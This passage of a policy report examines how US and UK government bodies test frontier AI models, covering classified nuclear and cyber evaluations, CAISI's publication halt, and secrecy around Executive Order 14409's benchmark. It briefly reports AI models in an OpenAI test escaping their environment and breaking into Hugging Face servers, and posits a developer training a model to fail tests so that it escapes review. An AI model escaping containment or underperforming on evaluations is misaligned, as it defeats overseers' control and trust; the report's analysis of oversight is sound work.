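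Anthropic then fell out with the government because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded that the company allow every lawful use. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that could keep military contractors from working with it. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation the following week, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

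In NNSA's clearest statement, on 6 March, a spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" but did not mention the safety tests (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). President Trump had given agencies six months, until around late August, to phase the technology out. Read literally, his order would also stop the tests, because NNSA cannot test Claude without running it.

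In practice, parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* carried a June Associated Press report in which an unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to search highly sensitive government computer systems for weaknesses. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cited a source who said the same month that Anthropic had completed government testing of its Fable model before releasing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* described a contract, then close to completion, with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from NNSA. None of these reports mentions NNSA or nuclear tests.

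No public source shows whether NNSA was still testing Claude after March 2026. Given the order, it is reasonable to suspect that the tests stopped, at least for a time. But the cooperation with other agencies shows that the order was not applied everywhere, and pre-release testing by "the government" could have included nuclear questions. The public would probably not have noticed a halt, since neither NNSA nor Anthropic had been publishing results.

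The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the company does not need the government's permission to use it. But if NNSA has withdrawn, Anthropic has lost the people who could update the list of warning signs or test newer models against classified knowledge. Anthropic could take its biology tests to other virologists if it fell out with SecureBio, but no private organization can lawfully offer what NNSA does. A developer that relies on cleared government reviewers therefore needs a testing agreement separate from its sales to the government, so that a dispute over one does not end the other.

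## Two government institutes: testing in secret and publishing results

NNSA's tests of Claude became part of a wider plan on 24 October 2024, when President Biden divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI companies. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute was to test new models before their release, if the developers agreed, without using classified information. Agencies with relevant secrets would run classified tests alongside it.

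| Risk | Who leads unclassified tests | Who leads classified tests | Deadline for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop the ability to test within 120 days |
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop the ability to test within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute | Nobody yet | Plan within 210 days, pilot project within 270 |
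| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | Nobody | None |

The memorandum asked the Energy Department for more than one round of tests. NNSA was to build systems that could use Restricted Data, and to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test models as the developer supplied them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Each year the department would report to the president and say whether action was needed to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data. Officials had evidently considered that a company's model might produce nuclear secrets.

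Every agency that tested a model was to send its results to the institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. The institute would pass any warnings to the developer and report its own findings to the president at least once a year. The memorandum's section on testing did not require anyone to publish a result, so any public report would depend on what the institute chose to release and whether its superiors allowed it.

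### A classified plan for biology

For biology, the White House wanted to find out whether classified tests were workable before assigning them to anyone. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap covering the scope, scale and priority of such tests. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help judge whether proposed tests were feasible. The Energy Department would also set up a pilot project with the necessary facilities. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (Department of Energy, 2024) described the department's role as leading on nuclear risks and coordinating across the government on chemical and biological ones.

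The roadmap also had to explain how the government would keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing such weapons, and a secret programme in which government scientists ask a model for attack plans and grade the answers could look like a breach. Secrecy therefore carries a diplomatic risk in biology that it does not carry in nuclear testing, because the United States openly keeps a nuclear arsenal. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the purpose and rules of the tests, even if they kept the questions secret.

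The three agencies had until late May 2025, four months after a new administration took office, to finish the roadmap. It is unclear whether they wrote it. They were to send it to the president's national security adviser, so it could exist without the public knowing.

The instruction to write it ceased to apply on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum that rescinded and replaced Biden's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum "an outdated document" that had burdened the government's adoption of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals mostly with how soldiers and intelligence officers can get and use the best models. Its public text doesn't mention the Commerce Department, CAISI, or testing models for biological or chemical dangers. It orders a classified annex within 90 days. The annex might include a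 successor to the roadmap, but only people with access to it can tell.

When Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, he removed the White House's instruction to test models, but the agencies could probably still test them. NNSA had begun testing Claude six months before Biden signed the memorandum, and CAISI was still testing models after Trump replaced it.

One clause in the new memorandum is relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and the government. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year on listed grounds, which include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying a company's models and still test them, but only if its head granted an exception and reported it to the White House.

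### CAISI's tests

The institute needed help from other agencies because it was small and civilian. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. Members lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint red teaming. A biologist from one agency and a weapons specialist from another can examine the same model without the institute having to employ either.

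Access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased advanced models. It did not say how many models or developers were involved, or how many of the evaluations used classified material.

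Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A tester who uses the ordinary version may learn only that the model refuses to answer, which shows little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Removing the safeguards lets testers examine that ability separately, but it also produces the most dangerous transcripts. OpenAI also gave such a model to SecureBio, an evaluator outside the government.

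The new agreements also allow for classified work. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST wrote more cautiously that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which leaves open whether any such test had happened or would happen.

### What CAISI published

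Little of this work reached the public even before the halt of 2026. In late 2024, under its old name, the institute published tests it had run jointly with its British counterpart on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The best-known evaluations it published after becoming CAISI all concern Chinese models.

The first evaluation covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship might also pose risks. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

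CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model on price. Depending on the task, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI was therefore willing to publish findings that favoured a Chinese company over American ones, at least on price.

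CAISI also publishes guidance and research. NIST's news list in early June 2026 included a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after release and a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that helped run the British trial of a secure enclave.

There is an innocent explanation for the emphasis on China. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and had made no promises to their developers. An American company that lends CAISI an unreleased model without safeguards expects discretion, and it could stop cooperating if a critical report appeared. Even so, CAISI's recent reports contain much more about how Chinese models compare with American ones than about what the government found when it tested the American models for dangerous abilities.

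### The halt in publishing

CAISI stopped speaking publicly in the same few months that it lost two directors. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded Burns and announced the May agreements. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the department and the White House did not immediately respond when asked why.

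In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources said that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the halt was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order, which set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, on 2 June. The sources also said that officials had earlier told CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements until the order was finished.

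This account links the halt to the order in time but does not establish that the order required the halt. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not confirm the instruction or give a reason for it. The same unnamed people said that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence over model testing, and that others were annoyed because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between offices could therefore explain the silence just as well as concern for secrecy.

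Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter on 30 June in which Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Whatever the reason, such findings are hardly hazardous, because knowing how often a chatbot repeats a government's slogans doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

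Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, cited two sources who said that CAISI's tests and research were continuing as before during the halt. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its technical capabilities. Transformer nevertheless concluded that his office's evaluations counted for little. Without a public summary, outsiders could not judge whether the tests supported the controls, contradicted them or had no bearing on them.

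By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described this arrangement anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

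Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, because a tester that reports to the White House may find it easier to get a dangerous model delayed but has less freedom to contradict the White House in public.

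### The British institute

Like CAISI, UK AISI tests models by agreement and cannot order a developer to submit a model or delay a release. Transformer reports that UK AISI cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

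The institute does not require every employee to hold a high clearance. In its 2024 and 2025 job advertisements, it generally asked for the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, work history and criminal record that Britain does not count as a full clearance. It preferred people who could also pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and asked for more only for particular posts. An employer can hire much more widely this way than if everyone had to be cleared for the most sensitive files.

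The institute's publication policy is also selective. When it set out its approach to testing in early 2024, it planned to publish only parts of its results and to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also wanted to keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. These exceptions could justify withholding almost anything, so the institute's openness depends on how it applies them.

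In practice, UK AISI has published a fair amount about the most capable American models. Its 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 describe how the models performed on cyber ranges, closed computer networks built for practising attacks. The reports explain the test design, give success rates and discuss the limits of the results, but leave out the attack methods. Some of its other findings reach the public through the developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

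An invented example shows how much a reader can do with the three things these reports contain. Suppose a government tester builds a range in which an attacker must break into one computer, steal passwords, move through the network and reach a protected database. One model reaches the database in four of 20 attempts, and another in six. The tester publishes these numbers and the outline of the range but keeps the commands and the software flaws secret.

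With so few attempts, at a 95% confidence level, the first model's true success rate could be from about 6% to 44%, and the second's from about 12% to 54%. These ranges overlap too much to show which model is better at attacking. If the tester had published only a verdict that the second model was more dangerous, outsiders could not have known how weak the evidence was.

The stated limits matter just as much. At a 20% success rate, an attacker who could try ten times without consequences would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. Readers therefore need to know whether anyone was defending the range. Disclosing that nobody was would not help an attacker, because it describes the test rather than any real company's defences.

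Attackers can learn from such a report which model to try, and an inexperienced attacker could pick up a sequence of steps from a detailed outline of the cyber range. Naming the best models adds little risk, because their developers advertise them and publish their scores on cyber tests. The tester can limit the risk from the outline by describing the stages of an attack in general terms, as computer security textbooks do.

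Cleared reviewers could still check two things that an outsider can't check from a report like this: whether the range resembles a real network that the government worries about, and whether the model discovered a flaw that the tester had not planted. An unplanted flaw would be a serious finding, because other networks might contain it too. The tester would have to keep it secret until the software's owner had repaired it, and tell only people who could help with the repair.

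### Why one institute publishes and the other does not

UK AISI publishes more than CAISI, although it has closer links to an intelligence agency. The institutes' powers do not explain the difference, since neither can compel a developer to do anything. CAISI's place in a civilian standards agency, if anything, made publishing easier, because much of its work was meant to be unclassified. A testing body can evidently have contact with secret work and still publish useful reports, provided it can separate what it learned by running a model from what it learned from secrets.

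The difference in funding explains more. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both estimates imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. It can afford to build elaborate tests and spend more time looking for weaknesses in each model, which probably accounts for some of its findings in the developers' system cards.

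But a small budget does not explain why CAISI stopped publishing. It was publishing in the spring of 2026 with the same money, and it continued testing after the reports ended. Testing is the expensive part of the work, and a short public summary of a completed test costs little.

That leaves decisions by political superiors as the most likely cause of the halt. The reported instruction from Cairncross, the missing announcement and the removal of Burns all support this explanation, although the report of the instruction rests on unnamed sources and the White House has not explained any of them. The British government could exert similar control, because UK AISI is part of a government department and a minister who disliked its reports could tell it to stop. Its chief technology officer's second job brings it at least as close to the prime minister as CAISI was to the president before the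 new reporting line. But British leaders have so far wanted the reports published.

UK AISI may find it easier to publish results because the companies are foreign. When it publishes a weakness in an American model, it does not embarrass a national champion or complicate a decision about export controls. American officials face both problems. They also buy the models for the armed forces and want them to sell abroad. These interests give them reasons unrelated to weapons to keep a test result private.

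The administration could defend a pause on security grounds. By June 2026 some models could carry out cyberattacks, and the government was designing a new system to measure that ability. It would be reasonable to stop publishing for a few weeks while officials decided which results were sensitive. By November, five months later, that argument was much weaker. It was never convincing for results about price, censorship or general ability, and a halt on all of CAISI's assessments makes no distinction between those and a working exploit.

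The halt also protects less than it would if CAISI were the only tester. UK AISI examines many of the same American models and publishes some of its findings, which an adversary can use to learn roughly how capable the models are. CAISI has good reason to keep the results of its classified tests secret, since those tests may use American intelligence that the British reports do not contain. For unclassified tests, the halt mainly forces Americans to rely on a foreign government, or on the developers themselves, to learn how dangerous American models are.

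## The classified cyber benchmark of Executive Order 14409

UK AISI publishes how often a model succeeds in its cyber tests but withholds the attack methods. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US officials to build a fully classified cyber benchmark. It would be a standard set of tests with a threshold for identifying the AI models most capable of hacking.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. In May, Trump abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model. An early draft would also have made the arrangement compulsory.

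### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for using it. Three officials lead the work: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of NIST.

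The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could guide someone through making a nerve agent. The order does not define either quoted phrase.

The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. It names no one else to decide, and critics of the order assume that the NSA Director does this too. NIST helps design the benchmark, but the Director is not required to consult it about the determination, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, has no guaranteed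 say.

Officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't mention clearances, so officials could offer only a score, a declassified summary, or full results for people who hold clearances. Hickok (2026) warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that even a model's developers may not learn the results if they lack clearances. Since clearances can take months, a company would need to start the process well before the review.

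Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking networks. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days after the government gets access, for example 44 days if the partners receive the model two weeks before general release. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but the order leaves the details to the framework.

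Under a final clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but the clause does not restrict what officials may do under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue a directive to Anthropic, with 90 minutes to comply. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review would know about both cases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

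### A framework that is unclassified but unpublished

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for the document. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official's comment to Axios on the decision not to publish: just because things are unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

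Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who told Axios what they had heard about White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects these reports. The framework is said to cover closed-source systems, which only the developer can copy or alter, if they have advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. It apparently does not define "advanced" or specify how great the risk must be. Open-source models are exempt. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees would have only restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

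The logging sounds sensible, because the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The reported definition is puzzling because it does not mention hacking. Either the framework covers more than the order does or Axios's sources simplified the definition, and it is impossible to tell which without the text.

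The White House has also withheld the names of the trusted partners, and has not said whether they include any foreign government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organizations had access to restricted models by early August, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the top products of American developers and would exempt lower-cost software.

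### The lawsuit and the coalition letter

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed freedom-of-information requests with four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate repairs to software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not reply within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to speed up a request. The White House science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

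Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It asked a federal court in Washington to order a search for the records by 15 September and their release by the end of the month, along with a list of any documents withheld and the legal ground for withholding each one. The NRC had to produce a similar list in the Diablo Canyon case.

Protect Democracy states that it does not want classified information and has not asked for the benchmarks or thresholds. This strengthens its case, because the government cannot answer it by citing the danger of publishing test questions. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Both claims may be true of the benchmark without applying to an unclassified document about procedure. The agencies may still have other defences,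 because freedom-of-information law also protects some unclassified records, such as companies' confidential business information.

The group says it needs the records quickly because officials apply the framework to each new model. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, several models would already have gone through the process.

A coalition of 28 organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Its members, who disagree about much else, include the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute and the left-leaning Public Citizen and Center for American Progress. The coalition accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions. It asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argues that Congress needs this information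 to write its own rules for AI.

The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the document. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. As of December 2026, there appear to be no reports of the framework's release or of a ruling in the lawsuit.

### Why officials would keep a cyber test secret

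The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Both jobs depend partly on knowing about weaknesses that others have missed. If NSA staff built a test around an attack method that only they knew, anyone who read the test would learn the method, and foreign governments could defend against it. Gaps in the test could be just as informative. If a benchmark of several hundred tasks had none on power station control systems, an adversary might infer that the government was weak there. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

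If the test were published, a dishonest developer could also train a model to fail its tasks while leaving the model's general hacking ability intact, and the model would then escape review. The developer has more reason to want a low score than a high one, because a high score can delay a release by a month. With most benchmarks, the worry is instead that a model has seen the answers and scores too high. Someone who wanted a better hacking tool could also train a model to solve the published tasks.

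Some of the most useful test items are unpatched software flaws. If no one has written about a flaw, a model cannot have memorized how to exploit it, so finding and exploiting it is good evidence of skill. But publishing the item would give attackers a target until the software's maker releases a patch and users install it. The same applies to any other flaw that a model unexpectedly finds during the test. GOLD EAGLE, which the White House announced on 14 July, could pass such a flaw to the people who need to fix it.

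Semafor also argues that the review gives the government a head start in learning what the next models can do. It says this knowledge is useful for attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway.

### What each reason covers and how long it lasts

These reasons apply to different parts of the process. The table shows what an outsider would gain if officials published each part separately.

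| Part of the process | Reveals what the NSA can find or detect? | Helps a developer train to the test? | Exposes an unrepaired flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Score at which a model is covered | Hardly, without the tasks | A little | No |
| Kinds of ability that trigger a review | Only if described narrowly | A little | No |
| Steps, deadlines and appeals | No | No | No |
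| Verdict on a model | No | No | No |

The reasons for keeping the tasks secret are strong, but they do not last forever. A security flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, which may take weeks for a web browser and years for hospital equipment. The risk that developers will train their models specifically to pass a task ends when officials stop using that task. A secret NSA method can stay valuable for many years, until somebody else discovers it or the technology changes.

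Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Seventy recreate flaws that software makers repaired long ago, 20 use flaws that are still open, and ten rely on methods known only to the NSA. Officials would have to keep all 100 secret while the test was in use, because developers could train their models on any that were published, even those based on old flaws. If officials replaced the test two years later, they could release the 70 and, assuming the open flaws had been repaired, most of the 20, while keeping the last ten secret.

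In this invented test of 100 tasks, the threshold is 60 and a new model solves 57, so officials declare that it is not covered. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate on such tasks runs from about 47% to 66%, so the true rate may well be above the threshold. An outsider who knew only these three numbers could see how close the decision was and ask officials to run more tests, and the numbers would not help anyone break into a computer.

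There is little reason to worry that attackers will use a published score to choose a model once its developer is advertising it. The worry is much stronger before release, because announcing that a company's model had crossed the threshold would show foreign spies what was worth stealing. This is a reason to delay publishing the verdict until the model is available, and perhaps to withhold it for longer if the company never releases the model.

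A published score might also help a developer stop just short of the threshold, although this would be hard to do without seeing the tasks. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer determined to avoid review can simply refuse to take part.

None of the reasons for secrecy applies to the review procedure. Foreign hackers gain nothing from knowing how long a review may last, who can extend it or how a developer can appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy proposes that a model be released by default if officials run out of time, that they give written reasons for any restriction, and that they produce yearly statistics on the number, length and results of reviews. Officials could publish all of this without revealing any of the benchmark's tasks. They would have reason to withhold some practical details, such as the layout of the room that holds the models,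 but could redact these before releasing the document.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors know what counts as a violation but do not publish a bank's customer files. The comparison works for the procedure but less well for the benchmark, because disclosing a cyber benchmark could help someone carry out attacks, and disclosing bank rules creates no similar risk.

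OpenAI's security incident in July gives some idea of how soon detailed cyber evidence can be published. AI models in an internal OpenAI test escaped their environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy cites this as the kind of disclosure that safety research needs. The precedent is imperfect because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI had no secret intelligence methods to protect. But it suggests that officials should have to justify keeping a whole class of cyber evidence secret indefinitely.

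### The comparison with encryption exports

The government has combined a public threshold with secret methods before. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption used published key lengths for decades, while the government kept its methods for assessing the technology classified.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the length of a key in bits determines how many keys are possible. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In the 1990s American companies could export software with 40-bit keys fairly easily but faced much tighter rules for stronger products, and officials later raised the limit for the looser rules to 56 bits. A company could tell which rules applied from its product's key length, so the NSA did not have to explain which codes it could break or how quickly.

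The published limit let foreign buyers guess that Washington allowed 40-bit keys because the NSA could break them. The government published it anyway, since exporters could not have obeyed a secret rule.

Hacking ability is harder to measure than key length, which is a fixed property of the product. Testers learn what a model can do only by trying it, and the result depends on how much effort they make. The amount of computation used to train a model is closer to key length, because the developer knows it in advance. An earlier federal rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. De Mooy calls such a number a screen, not a definition of risk. A developer can keep its computation just below the threshold, efficient methods can achieve more with the same amount, and later training can add abilities with little more.

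She therefore suggests two stages. Developers would use a public measure of computation or general ability to see whether to expect a review, and officials would then use a classified test to decide whether the model was covered. Companies could plan their releases while every test task stayed secret. The public measure would miss some small models that are unusually good at hacking, so officials would also need a published procedure for calling in models below the threshold. The encryption precedent supports such a public screen, but it less strongly supports publishing the exact score a model must reach on the classified test.

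### Objections to the NSA's role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The officials whom the Director must consult may disagree with him, but they all serve the same president. Regulators commonly write and apply their own rules, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but the Commission's rules are public, and companies and opponents can challenge its decisions in court. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision.

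The NSA also has an interest in offensive operations, so when it finds a flaw in software that a foreign government uses, it may prefer exploiting the flaw to having the maker repair it. Early access to a model like Mythos could help it find many more such flaws. The order allows conditions on how the government may use a developer's model, and these might stop the NSA from using the review to collect flaws for its own operations. If such conditions exist, they are in the unpublished framework. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the American government's existing interagency procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw.

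The best reply is that the NSA's experience of carrying out attacks also qualifies it to judge an attacker's tools. Its staff know which steps of an intrusion are difficult and which only look impressive, and few civilian agencies have comparable expertise. The order also gives the NSA partners with different interests. CISA is responsible for defence, and the Treasury leads the clearinghouse that gets flaws repaired. Whether this is enough depends on which agencies can overrule the others, and officials could publish that rule without risk.

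Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and can ask for classified briefings, but members who hear of a problem in a closed briefing cannot easily discuss it with outside experts, and the rest of Congress may never learn of it.

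Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that government involvement in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, which was in such a conflict, lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks. Officials may have had sound security reasons. There is no public evidence that they held Anthropic to a different standard from its competitors, but without a published standard, neither the company's critics nor its defenders can check.

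Small developers have a more practical complaint. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, argues that this gives established companies an advantage. Large developers can prepare for a review while still training a model, whereas a newcomer approaching the threshold might learn the terms only after making plans with customers and investors.

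Defenders can reply that few small companies could afford to train a covered model, and that exempting open-source developers spares them a burden. Both points are reasonable for the 30-day review, but they don't help the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. Those volunteers have no published way to become trusted partners, though they would benefit from early access to a model that finds flaws in their code.

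The exemption is also odd on security grounds. A hacker gains as much from a capable open model as from a closed one, and no one can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The government may have concluded that a voluntary scheme could not influence foreign developers, who release many of the best open models. It could still run the benchmark on those models as soon as they appear and warn the operators of power stations and hospitals if one crosses the threshold.

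## Bills, national laboratories and contract-bound evaluators

Under Executive Order 14409, developers decide whether to submit a model for review. Neither the developer nor the government has to publish the result, and CBS News reported that neither has to disclose that the developer took part. A Senate bill would make testing compulsory but keep it classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposes placing outside research centres between developers and the agencies that decide. OpenAI has signed agreements that let four private organizations examine some of its unreleased models and training records.

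### A compulsory programme at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a programme for testing "advanced" AI systems, defined as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by passing another law.

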